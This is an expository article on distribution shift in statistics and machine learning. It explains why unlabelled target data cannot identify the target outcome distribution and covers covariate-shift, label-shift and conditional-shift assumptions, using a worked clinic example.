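# Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the target outcome distribution, and how uncertainty classes replace identifying assumptions

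## Source data, target data and the ways they can differ

Distribution shift occurs when people apply a statistical model to a population that differs from the one it was trained on. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) mentions credit scoring, where lenders fit models to approved customers and then use them on rejected applicants. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) works through an example in which a model trained on patients at a hospital in Budapest must predict heart disease from age and cholesterol at a hospital in Long Beach, California. The Budapest patients are younger on average, so a linear boundary that separates the sick from the healthy there is in the wrong place for the Long Beach patients.

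The problem is harder when nobody has recorded any outcomes in the new population. This happens often, because outcomes tend to be slower or more expensive to collect than inputs. In a medical example from *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025), doctors can easily take a current patient's physical measurements, but the patient's condition after treatment is expensive or difficult to establish. Machine-learning researchers call this task unsupervised domain adaptation. The inputs from the new population show what kind of people are in it, but not how outcomes depend on those inputs. One can make an assumption about this dependence, usually that it is the same as in the source population, or choose a model that performs acceptably across a set of dependences that might hold.

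### The setting

A *source* is a population that supplies labelled training data, and the *target* is the population on which people will use the model. Suppose there are L sources. Source l supplies n_l pairs (X, Y), drawn independently from a joint distribution P_l. X stands for the covariates, meaning everything the model may use as input, and Y is the outcome, often called the label when it is a category. The target has its own joint distribution Q, but its data contain only N draws of X, because the corresponding values of Y were not recorded.

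*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting for categorical outcomes, and *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) uses it for numerical ones. Guo and colleagues also assume that N is much larger than any n_l, since unlabelled records are easier to obtain. Where a single source is enough to make a point, we drop the subscript and write P for the source distribution.

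Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways of splitting it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

In the left-hand split, we first draw a patient's covariates and then draw the outcome from the second factor, P(Y|X), which is the distribution of outcomes among patients with those covariates. Prediction requires this conditional outcome distribution. In the other split, we first draw the outcome and then draw the covariates from their distribution given that outcome.

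Both equations hold for every joint distribution, whatever the direction of cause. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) links each split to a causal direction. In credit card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, which matches P(X) · P(Y|X). In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, which matches P(Y) · P(X|Y). The causal direction affects which factor one should expect to stay the same in another population.

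### A clinic with one test

An invented example keeps the quantities small enough to check by hand. In a source clinic half the patients are ill. A test comes back positive for 80% of the ill and for 20% of the healthy. X is the test result, Y is illness, and the clinic has recorded both for everyone:

| Source clinic | Ill | Healthy | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 40% | 10% | 50% |
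| Negative test | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| All patients | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each row gives the conditional outcome distribution for one test result. The probability of illness is 40/50 = 0.8 after a positive test and 10/50 = 0.2 after a negative one.

In the target clinic, 65% of patients test positive and 35% test negative, but nobody has recorded who is ill. The same table for this clinic would have only the right-hand column and the grand total filled in.

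In the source clinic, 0.8 is both the probability of a positive test given illness (a column calculation) and the probability of illness given a positive test (a row calculation). The two are equal only because half the patients are ill and the test is as accurate for healthy patients as for ill ones. In another clinic, one could stay at 0.8 while the other changed.

### What can change between populations

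With P for a source and Q for the target, the definitions are these.

- *Covariate shift*: Q(X) ≠ P(X). The definition places no condition on Y given X.
- *The covariate-shift assumption*: only the distribution of X differs, so that Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X) at all covariate values that occur in the target.
- *Conditional outcome shift*: Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X) for covariate values that have positive probability in the target.
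- *Label shift*: Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), while Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y).

The two sets of test results are enough to establish covariate shift, because the share of positive tests is 50% in the source clinic and 65% in the target clinic. The other three entries concern the blank cells. Under the covariate-shift assumption, a patient who tests positive in the target clinic is still ill with probability 0.8. Conditional outcome shift means that this probability, or the 0.2 for a negative test, has changed, perhaps because a second disease in the area also triggers the test. Under label shift, the test still catches 80% of the ill and raises a false alarm for 20% of the healthy, but the proportion of ill patients is different.

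These definitions overlap. If the proportion of ill patients rises and the test behaves as before, a positive result becomes stronger evidence of illness, so label shift normally involves a conditional outcome shift too. The label shift assumption also rules out some changes that occur in practice. For example, Lang and Liu point out that COVID-19 changed the distribution of symptoms even among patients whose disease was known.

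Lee and Ma assume less than full covariate shift. They require the average outcome at each covariate value to be the same in source and target, but let the spread around that average differ. For a yes-or-no outcome such as illness, their assumption is equivalent to the full one, because the average is the probability of illness and determines the whole distribution.

Covariate shift and conditional outcome shift can also occur together, though researchers have disagreed about how often. For problems like credit card fraud, Moreno-Torres and colleagues defined concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. They placed changes in both among the "other" shifts, which they considered rarer and impossible to solve. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) instead holds that P(X) and P(Y|X) very often change at the same time. Wang and colleagues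 and Guo and colleagues allow the target to differ from every source in P(X), P(Y|X) or both.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, drawn from two social science projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. They treated one site as the source and another as the target, adjusted for participants' recorded characteristics (age, gender, education, income, political ideology), and built intervals meant to contain the target site's result. The intervals contained it less often than intended, so the sites differed in ways that the recorded covariates did not account for, even though the laboratories were following a common protocol. On a standardised scale, however, this remaining conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues limit that finding to settings like theirs, where experimenters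 try to keep conditions alike. The finding also concerns the effects of experimental treatments, which is somewhat different from predicting individual outcomes.

### Two terms with two meanings each

"Covariate shift" is used even less consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found conflicting definitions in the literature. Shimodaira's original definition refers only to a difference in the density of the covariates. Several later ones also require Y given X to stay the same. Under another, covariate shift occurs precisely when Y given X changes, and one paper gives two definitions that are not equivalent. Even the original can be read in more than one way, since Lee and Ma take Shimodaira's model to assume that the conditional distributions are fully equal.

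Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed a standard definition of covariate shift that includes the equality and applies only where the covariates cause the outcome. Under this definition, the clinic example could not show covariate shift, because the illness causes the test result.

Usage of *covariate shift* is still split. Lee and Ma define it to require that the distribution of Y given X stays the same. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) calls that stability the "standard covariate-shift assumption". Guo and colleagues mean only that the distribution of X has changed, and allow the distribution of Y given X to change too. Someone who reports that a deployed model "faces covariate shift" may therefore be describing only the inputs, or may also be making an unchecked claim about outcomes. Using *covariate shift* for the change in X and *covariate-shift assumption* for the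 claim about Y given X avoids this confusion.

"Conditional shift" can mean a change in either of two conditional distributions. Jin and colleagues use it for a change in the distribution of the outcome Y given the covariates X, and Kouw and Loog likewise list it as another name for concept shift. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it for a change in the distribution of X given Y, within certain constraints, while P(Y) stays fixed. *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a prediction model for tabular data, also uses the term this way, generating artificial conditional shifts by changing the features within each class while holding the class proportions constant. The "general conditional shift" in Lang and Liu's title also concerns X given Y, but they let P(Y) change as well. They assume that the ratio Q(X|Y)/P(X|Y) is the same function of X for every outcome.

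The two meanings are related because changing X given Y usually changes Y given X, but not always. For example, a test might have three results, negative, unclear and positive, with illness probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. At first, a third of patients get each result. If the shares of negative and positive results then fall by equal amounts, the share of unclear results rises to match, and the three probabilities stay the same, half the patients are ill both before and after. The distribution of results among the ill has changed, so this is a conditional shift in the 2013 sense, even though Y given X has not changed.

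The term *conditional outcome shift* is unambiguous. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) uses it and gives one possible cause: a hospital could introduce a protocol for heart-failure patients with particular diagnoses, which could change their risk of readmission. The shift is also called posterior drift, concept shift or Y|X shift.

Label shift has even more names. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, list prior probability shift, class-prior change, global drift and target shift, among others. "Target shift" can confuse anyone reading about source and target populations, because its "target" is the variable to predict.

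### Risk, the density ratio and overlap

A *loss function* puts a number on a single prediction once the outcome is known, for instance 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss, the average over a whole population, so one predictor has a source risk and a target risk and the two can be far apart. Consider the rule that declares a patient ill exactly when the test is positive. In the source clinic it goes wrong for the 10% of patients who are healthy with a positive test and the 10% who are ill with a negative one, which makes its risk 0.2. In the target clinic its risk is

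0.65 × Q(healthy | positive) + 0.35 × Q(ill | negative),

and the target's records supply the two weights but neither of the probabilities.

The *density ratio* is the target density of the covariate X divided by its source density. For the clinics it is 0.65/0.50 = 1.3 at a positive test and 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 at a negative one. Its main use is to reweight source examples. If we have 100 source patients and count each of the 50 positives as 1.3 patients and each of the 50 negatives as 0.7, we get 65 positives and 35 negatives, the same mix as in the target clinic. The weighted average of any quantity that depends only on the test result then equals the target average.

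But the reweighted patients keep their source illness records, so 80% of the reweighted positives are still ill. Reweighting therefore gives the target risk only if the covariate-shift assumption holds. Correcting for every difference would require the ratio of the two populations' joint densities of X and Y, and Kouw and Loog note that estimating this ratio takes labelled data from both populations.

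The density ratio also requires the source density to be above zero wherever the target has patients, a condition called *overlap*. The clinics satisfy it because both test results occur in both places. If the target clinic used a newer test that sometimes returned "inconclusive", the ratio at that value would involve division by zero, because the source would contain no patients with that result. Lee and Ma assume overlap by taking the ratio to be finite everywhere. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) imposes a stronger condition of the same type on the joint distribution, called absolute continuity, under which any event with probability zero in the source must also have probability zero in the target. The source may still contain kinds of patients that the target lacks, and they receive weight zero.

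Without overlap, some of the definitions above also no longer apply. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that a conditional probability has no determinate value on a region where the covariates have probability zero. For patients with an inconclusive result, there is therefore no determinate P(Y|X) to compare with Q(Y|X), so the question of whether their conditional outcome distribution has shifted has no answer.

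Overlap can also hold but be thin. If patients over 80 make up 1% of the source and 30% of the target, reweighting multiplies the weight of each one by 30, and a few unusual cases can then strongly affect the whole model. With several sources, the condition applies to each one separately. A clinic that has never treated anyone over 80 supplies no outcome distribution for that age group, however many records it holds on younger patients.

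## Why unlabelled target covariates do not determine the outcome distribution

A quantity is *identifiable* if the distributions of the observed data determine its value. We can prove that a quantity is not identifiable by describing two situations that generate data with the same distribution but give the quantity different values. A larger sample cannot show which situation is real, because it only makes the estimate of their shared distribution more precise.

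We observe the distributions P_1, …, P_L of covariates and outcomes in the sources, but only the covariate distribution Q(X) in the target. We want Q(Y|X).

### Every conditional outcome distribution fits the data

Let R(y|x) be any conditional outcome distribution whatsoever. For each covariate value x it gives probabilities for the possible outcomes, and these sum to one. Pairing it with the target covariate distribution gives a candidate for the target's joint distribution:

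Q_R(x, y) = Q(x) · R(y|x).

If Q_R were the true target, the unlabelled sample would consist of draws of X alone, and the probability of drawing x would be

Σ_y Q(x) · R(y|x) = Q(x) · Σ_y R(y|x) = Q(x).

R has dropped out. (For a numerical outcome, an integral replaces the sum.) It is also absent from the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set under a candidate:

∏_l ∏_i P_l(x_li, y_li) · ∏_j Q(x_j).

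The first part of the likelihood covers the labelled source examples, and the second covers the N target inputs. Since neither contains R, all candidates have the same likelihood at every sample size. Any estimator of Q(Y|X) therefore has the same output distribution under every candidate, so it can converge to the true Q(Y|X) under at most one of them.

In the target clinic, 65% of patients test positive. Write a for the share of ill patients among the positives and b for the share among the negatives. The prevalence of illness is then 0.65a + 0.35b. The data place no restriction on a and b, so the prevalence can be anything from 0 (when a = b = 0) to 1 (when a = b = 1). The *identified set*, meaning all values compatible with the observed distributions and the stated assumptions, is the whole interval. Here are five of the candidates, with the error rates of two simple rules:

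| Candidate for the target clinic | Ill among positives | Ill among negatives | Prevalence | Error of "ill if positive" | Error of "everyone is ill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Y given X as the source | 80% | 20% | 59% | 20% | 41% |
| Same X given Y as the source | 92% | 43% | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| Source probabilities swapped | 20% | 80% | 41% | 80% | 59% |
| Nobody is ill | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
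| Everybody is ill | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35% | 0% |

All five produce 65% positive tests. (For the second row, a prevalence of 75% is the only one at which the source clinic's test would come back positive for 65% of patients, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.)

More source clinics would add factors only to the first part of the likelihood. If the probability of illness after a positive test were 0.8 in each of 200 source clinics, 0.8 would be a sensible guess for the target clinic, provided we believed that the target resembles the sources. The target's records contain no outcomes with which to check that belief. Extra sources become useful once we state such a belief as a restriction, for instance that the target conditional is a weighted average of the source conditionals.

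The proof requires that every R is still a candidate once Q(X) is known. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) gives an example where this fails. The target inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred at height c, and the boundary between the two labels always passes through the centre of that segment and through the origin. The unlabelled inputs therefore determine c and the boundary, and a single labelled source point (anywhere but the origin) determines which side has which label. This fixes the labelling completely, but only because the learner knows beforehand how the slope of the boundary depends on the position of the inputs. If that prior knowledge is wrong, the learner cannot tell from the inputs.

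### Opposite labellings and the two-point bound

Non-identifiability would matter little if all the candidates called for similar predictions, but they do not. Suppose the outcome is binary, and let g be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each covariate value. Its opposite, g′ = 1 − g, is also a candidate. Whatever classifier h we choose, its prediction at each x agrees with exactly one of the two, so

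Pr(h(X) ≠ g(X)) + Pr(h(X) ≠ g′(X)) = 1,

where X follows the target covariate distribution. The larger of the two errors is at least one half. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, build their negative results on this identity. It also holds for noisy outcomes if we swap the probabilities of 0 and 1 at every x, as the first and third rows of the table illustrate: the errors of each rule add up to 100%.

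Guessing each patient's label by coin toss has an error of exactly one half under every labelling, so no classifier can do better in the worst case without some assumption about the target's outcomes. With K classes, the same reasoning uses K labellings, each a cyclic shift of the last. A classifier's errors under these labellings sum to K − 1, so its worst error is at least 1 − 1/K.

Worst-case error may be too pessimistic a measure, since real populations are not chosen to defeat the classifier. Dong and colleagues therefore measure a learner's average error over a probability distribution on source inputs, target inputs and labelling rules. The best learner then predicts the most probable label given the data. This is reasonable, but the analyst has to supply the distribution, and the observed data again cannot check what it assumes about how target outcomes relate to everything else.

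### What the target covariates do reveal

Target inputs identify Q(X), and together with the source inputs they identify the density ratio. This ratio shows whether the distribution of X has changed and whether the source lacks some kinds of patient found in the target. The inputs cannot show whether the distribution of Y given X has stayed the same.

Information about X alone can still be necessary. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem about three points on a line, with the origin in the middle. In every population the label is 1 at both ends and 0 at the origin. The source has a third of its cases at each point, while the target has half at the origin and half at one of the ends. The learner must output a classifier with a single straight boundary. No such classifier is right at all three points, because one that is right at the origin and one end is wrong at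 the other end. The learner therefore has to know which end the target occupies, which it can learn from a few unlabelled target inputs but not from any amount of labelled source data. However, both populations share the same labelling rule, so the target inputs only have to show where on the line accuracy matters.

### Target accuracy is not identifiable either

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that determining how often an existing model will be wrong in the target is, in general, no easier than finding the best target predictor. If we place no restriction on the classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable exactly when the target's conditional outcome distribution is.

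Q(X) and Q(Y|X) together determine the error of any classifier, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose two conditionals R and R′ both fit the data and differ on covariates that occur in the target. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever R gives outcome 1 a higher probability than R′ does, and 1 wherever R gives it a lower one. At each such x, the classifier's error probability is higher under R than under R′ by |R(1|x) − R′(1|x)|. The average of this difference over the target covariates is positive, so the same data are compatible with two different accuracies for this classifier.

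As a corollary, no single method of estimating accuracy works for all kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, where the same data give one error rate if Y given X is stable and another if X given Y is stable. In the clinics, the rule that everyone is ill has an error of 41% in the first case and 25% in the second. Garg and colleagues also state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but this is too strong and comes from a sign error in their derivation. The rule "ill if positive" has an error of 20% in both cases, and in their own example a cut halfway between the curves also has the same error in both cases when the source classes are equally common. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

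Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose an estimator. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy, then estimate target accuracy as the share of unlabelled target examples above the same threshold. On image and text benchmarks, the estimator was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. This is consistent with the theorem, because the threshold happened to work for the target data in those benchmarks, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail on some other shifts.

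*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) extends the impossibility to *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of plausible labels meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, called the *coverage*. The paper proves that any procedure that guarantees coverage for every possible target conditional without seeing target labels must output essentially useless sets in the worst case. The proof considers a target in which all K labels are equally likely whatever the input. A set of k labels then contains the true one with probability k/K, so 90% coverage requires sets that contain, on average, 90% of the labels.

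*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter goal, which is to reach the stated coverage within each class. Overall coverage can be high even when a rare disease is missed nearly every time. The proof compares two targets with the same inputs. In the first, a class c occurs only in region B of the covariate space. In the second, c also accounts for every case in region A, where the model's scores make it look implausible. A procedure without target labels behaves identically in both. To reach the stated coverage for c in the second target, it must include c in most of its sets on A, but in the first target those inclusions are unnecessary because c never occurs there.

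Let m be the share of target inputs in A, μ the share of all target cases that lie in B and belong to c, and α the permitted rate of misses. If θ = m/(m + μ) exceeds α, the procedure outputs an average of at least m(θ − α)/θ unnecessary labels per input in the first target. For example, if m = 0.2, μ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, then θ = 0.8. The procedure has to include c for at least 87.5% of the inputs in A, which adds an average of at least 0.175 labels per set in the first target.

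This is a statement about unrestricted shifts, and Han and colleagues stress that it does not condemn label-free methods on every shift. Their experiments, which set thresholds on source data and aimed for 90% coverage, had mixed results:

- When they moved a model that recognises human actions to a dataset recorded with different sensors, overall coverage fell to 50% and coverage of the worst class to zero. Setting a separate source threshold for each class made almost no difference.
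- From clip art to photographs, overall coverage was 98%, but one class had only 19%. Separate thresholds raised the worst class to 86%.
- From sketches to photographs, with 345 classes, separate thresholds raised the worst class from 46% to 62%. However, average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%, and the sets grew from about 5 labels to about 14.

The source thresholds did not indicate in advance which result to expect. Labelled target data solve the problem, but many labels are needed. With 60 classes, and 95% confidence that all of them reach 90% coverage, the procedure of Han and colleagues needs 74 labelled target examples per class before it can leave any class out of a set. Estimating every class's threshold to within ε requires a number of examples per class proportional to log K/ε².

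### Reweighting can help or harm on the same data

Three obstacles can prevent a model from adapting to a target, and papers on "hardness" or "impossibility" do not always distinguish them. The conditional outcome distribution may be unidentifiable even where source and target inputs overlap. The source may have no data in part of the target's input region. Or the distribution may be identifiable in principle but require an unrealistically large sample to estimate.

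Ben-David and colleagues give an example of non-identifiability with complete overlap. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. Target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The learner chooses a threshold t and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. (Ben-David and colleagues leave the width of the target interval general; here it is 0.1.)

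Without reweighting, the best threshold on source data is t = 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9, a tenth of the source. With reweighting, only source inputs above 0.9 count, because the density ratio is zero elsewhere. All of those have label 1, so the learner moves the threshold up to 1. On every target input, the unweighted classifier predicts 0 and the reweighted one predicts 1.

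The learner receives exactly the same data whether the target's labels are all 1, like the source's labels in that region, or all 0. Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to 0 in the first case, because the covariate-shift assumption holds, and increases it from 0 to 100% in the second, because the assumption fails.

The *joint error*, a common measure of how well two populations suit each other, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the learner's class can achieve. It does not predict the failure here, since it is 0.2 in the task where reweighting works and 0.1 in the task where reweighting fails, which makes the second task look slightly easier. Computing the joint error also requires target labels.

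### When source and target inputs do not overlap

The covariate-shift assumption can determine which of those two tasks is the true one only where source and target inputs overlap. Without overlap, the source has no conditional outcome distribution to carry over. Dong and colleagues state formally that even infinite data determine the labelling rule only on the *support* of the source, the region where source inputs occur.

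Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with interleaved points. For a small spacing ξ, source inputs are equally likely to be at ξ, 3ξ, 5ξ and so on, and all have label 0. Target inputs are equally likely to be at 0, 2ξ, 4ξ and so on, and all have label 1. The covariate-shift assumption holds because a single labelling rule (0 at odd multiples of ξ, 1 at even ones) applies to both populations, but the source contains no examples with label 1.

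With six points in each population, the probability of any interval differs by at most 1/6 between source and target, so the inputs are similar by this measure. But a threshold classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on at least five of the six target points. The joint error is 5/6. As the spacing shrinks, the difference between the inputs tends to zero and the joint error tends to one.

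Two theorems generalise these examples. They concern the joint error and the distance between the source and target inputs. The distance is measured on the regions where two classifiers in the learner's class can disagree, which are intervals for threshold classifiers.

1. The covariate-shift assumption and a small joint error are not sufficient for adaptation.
2. The covariate-shift assumption and a small distance between the inputs are not sufficient either.

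In each case, for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, there is a labelling rule that satisfies the conditions and gives the learner a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half. The proof of the second theorem uses the interleaved points and applies the two-point bound to two labelling rules that agree on the source and are opposite on the target. The proof of the first theorem interleaves source and target points in the same way inside the target interval of the reweighting example, so that both of its labelling rules satisfy the covariate-shift assumption.

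A small distance and a small joint error are together sufficient, even for a learner that ignores the target inputs and only minimises source error, because an earlier bound guarantees that the target error exceeds the source error by at most the sum of the two quantities. Ben-David and colleagues therefore call the covariate-shift assumption in a sense irrelevant in their setting. But their setting allows source and target inputs to be completely separate, which is the case where the assumption helps least. The joint error also depends on the target's labels, so anyone who relies on the bound is making an assumption about outcomes as well.

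Even when the source and target do not overlap, a learner can sometimes predict target labels accurately if there are few possible labelling rules. Dong and colleagues consider inputs on a circle, with labels separated by a straight line through the centre. The source is one quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, every target point lies directly across from a source point and must have the other label, so the best learner makes no errors. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the line may pass through it at an unknown angle. However much data the best learner receives, its error then averages 12.5% over all positions of the line, and 25% over those where the source quarter has only one label.

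### When the answer is identifiable but the sample is too small

Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every missing point a tiny source probability restores overlap in their examples without changing the behaviour they describe. The obstacle is then sample size. If the target's points have a total source probability of one in a billion, an unlimited source sample reveals their labels, but a sample of ten thousand will almost certainly contain none of them.

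The difficulty can persist without such extreme rarity, as Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, gives a detailed version of the proof. In their setting, the covariate-shift assumption holds, and every point is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. The learner also knows that the target's labels are either all 0 or all 1, so one labelled target example would be enough to complete the task.

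To see why this is still hard, suppose a finite set of possible inputs is divided at random into two equal halves. The source draws from the whole set, with label 1 in one half and 0 in the other. The target draws from only one half, and the learner must work out which one without knowing how the set is divided. A target input is informative only if it also appears in the labelled source sample. By the birthday paradox, such a match becomes likely only when the samples are about as large as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

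By Urner's theorem, if the permitted error and the permitted probability of failure add up to at most 1/4, the source and target samples must together contain at least √(ln 2 · |X|) − 1 examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. That is about 850 examples if an input consists of the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, and about 9 × 10¹⁴ if there are 100 questions. If the labelling rule can change only gradually, with Lipschitz constant L, a similar bound holds with (L + 1)^d in place of |X|, where d is the number of covariates. Even with this smoothness, the required number of examples is large when there are many covariates.

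The learner does not know the density ratio at individual points. Urner proves that unlabelled samples of moderate size suffice to estimate a lower bound on the source-to-target ratio over simple regions, such as intervals. But a good estimate at every point would solve the task above, so it must require samples as large as that task does.

Ben-David (2012) explains in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that prior knowledge also matters. Suppose the learner is given a suitably limited class of rules that contains a perfect one for the source. It can then learn the source task almost perfectly. If every point is also at least half as probable in the source as in the target, the target error is at most twice the source error, so unlabelled target data are unnecessary.

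If the class is instead known to contain a perfect rule for the target, unlabelled target data provably help. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which the total sample must still be large, but most of it can be unlabelled target inputs. In the example of the two halves, a few labelled source points are enough if the target sample is large enough to include one of them. The labelled sample then needs to be only as large as in ordinary supervised learning, where the required size depends on the *VC dimension* of the class (the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way). These results rely on the covariate-shift assumption, since a source label is useful for a matching target input only if the label is the same in both populations.

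## Assumptions that would identify the target, and which of them data can test

An identifying assumption rules out all but one of the conditional outcome distributions that fit the data. In the target clinic, where 65% of patients test positive, assuming covariate shift gives a prevalence of 59%, and assuming label shift gives 75%. Both figures come from the same records, so choosing between them depends on knowledge of how the clinics differ.

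### The covariate-shift assumption and importance weighting

The target risk of a predictor h is its average loss over target patients:

R_Q(h) = Σ_x Q(x) Σ_y Q(y|x) · ℓ(h(x), y).

The covariate-shift assumption lets us replace the unknown Q(y|x) with P(y|x). Overlap then lets us multiply and divide by P(x). With w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) for the density ratio, this gives

R_Q(h) = Σ_x P(x) · w(x) Σ_y P(y|x) · ℓ(h(x), y) = E_P[w(X) · ℓ(h(X), Y)].

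The last expression contains only source outcomes and the density ratio, so the data identify the target risk of every predictor. *Importance weighting* means choosing the predictor that minimises the sample version of this expression. The same substitution gives a prevalence of 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59 in the target clinic.

P(y|x) determines the best prediction at a given x, so the weights do not change it. They matter when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Weighting then makes the line fit best where target patients are common. A model flexible enough to learn P(y|x) exactly would reach the same answer without weights, given enough data.

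In practice w has to be estimated, and Lee and Ma note that importance weighting is very sensitive to errors in the estimate. They analyse a *doubly robust* alternative for numerical outcomes, which adds a preliminary model f₀ of the average outcome given x. It chooses the predictor f that minimises

(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) · [(y_i − f(x_i))² − (f₀(x_i) − f(x_i))²] + (1/N) Σ_j (f₀(x_j) − f(x_j))²,

where i runs over source examples and j over target inputs. The last sum treats the predictions of f₀ as if they were the missing target outcomes, and the first sum uses real source outcomes to correct for the mistakes in f₀. If w is right, the two terms containing f₀ cancel on average. If f₀ is right, the average of the square bracket at each x does not depend on f, so errors in w do not affect which f is best. In Lee and Ma's bound on the excess risk, the errors of w and f₀ therefore enter as a product.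 If each is 0.1, their product is only 0.01.

This protects against estimation error but not against a false assumption. Because f₀ is also fitted to source outcomes, both parts of the formula are wrong if the average outcome at a given x differs between source and target. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give an example with a cough as the only covariate. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but much stronger evidence during an epidemic, so a model that still uses the old probability will underestimate the risk for everyone who coughs.

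### Label shift and the proportions of each class

In the same epidemic, pneumonia may still produce a cough as often as before, as label shift assumes. The target covariates are then a mixture of the source's classes, with unknown proportions q(y):

Q(x) = Σ_y P(x|y) · q(y).

For the clinic, with prevalence π, this becomes 0.65 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π), so π = 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of illness for each test result:

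- after a positive test, 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.65 ≈ 0.92
- after a negative test, 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43.

The equation is hard to use directly when x is an X-ray image, because P(x|y) is then a distribution over images. Lipton and colleagues replace x with the output ŷ = f(x) of any existing classifier. Since ŷ depends on the patient only through x, its distribution within each class also stays fixed under label shift. This gives one linear equation for each possible output:

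Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ, y) · w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

Labelled source data supply the *confusion matrix* P(ŷ, y), which records how often each output occurs together with each true class. Unlabelled target data supply Q(ŷ). If the classifier simply reports the test result, the clinic's equations are

- 0.65 = 0.4 · w(ill) + 0.1 · w(healthy)
- 0.35 = 0.1 · w(ill) + 0.4 · w(healthy).

The solution is w(ill) = 1.5 and w(healthy) = 0.5. Multiplying these weights by the source proportions of 50% again gives 75% ill and 25% healthy. One can then retrain the model with each source example weighted by w(y).

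The classifier need not be accurate, but its confusion matrix must be invertible, and it is not if the classifier cannot distinguish two of the classes. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, so the method cannot handle a new disease. Lipton and colleagues later learned that epidemiologists had described a version of the estimator in 1966.

A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise. With two classes, the estimated prevalence is the share of positive outputs minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For the clinic's test, that difference is 0.6. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of the positive share is about 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.6 gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the prevalence. If the test detected 55% of the ill and raised a false alarm for 45% of the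 healthy, the difference would be 0.1 and the standard error of the prevalence would be about 15 points.

Sampling error can also make a weight negative. If 18% of target patients tested positive, the estimated prevalence would be −3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because otherwise errors on those examples would lower the training loss. But if a weight is further below zero than sampling error can explain, the assumption is false, and setting the weight to zero hides the evidence.

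Their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs produced good estimates of the class proportions and better predictions. However, they created the shifts by resampling each class, which guarantees that P(x|y) stays the same. The experiments therefore test the estimator, not the assumption. In a real clinic, a bad winter could make pneumonia cases more severe as well as more numerous, and the patients' X-rays would then look different.

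With several sources, the label shift assumption may hold for some and fail for others. For example, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, note that the same digit looks very different in MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). They assume that at most a known fraction of the sources violates label shift. For each source and each candidate set of class proportions, they measure the distance between the mixture of that source's classes and the target inputs. They then calculate how much each source's distance changes from its value at a rough first estimate of the proportions, and discard the permitted fraction of sources so that the remaining changes agree as closely as possible. This can remove a few bad sources, but if the target differs from every source in P(x|y), no source satisfies the assumption.

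### General conditional shift

Lang and Liu allow P(x|y) to change, provided that it changes by the same factor in every class:

Q(x|y) = h(x) · P(x|y) for every x and y.

Label shift is the special case h(x) = 1. The target covariates are now

Q(x) = h(x) · Σ_y q(y) · P(x|y),

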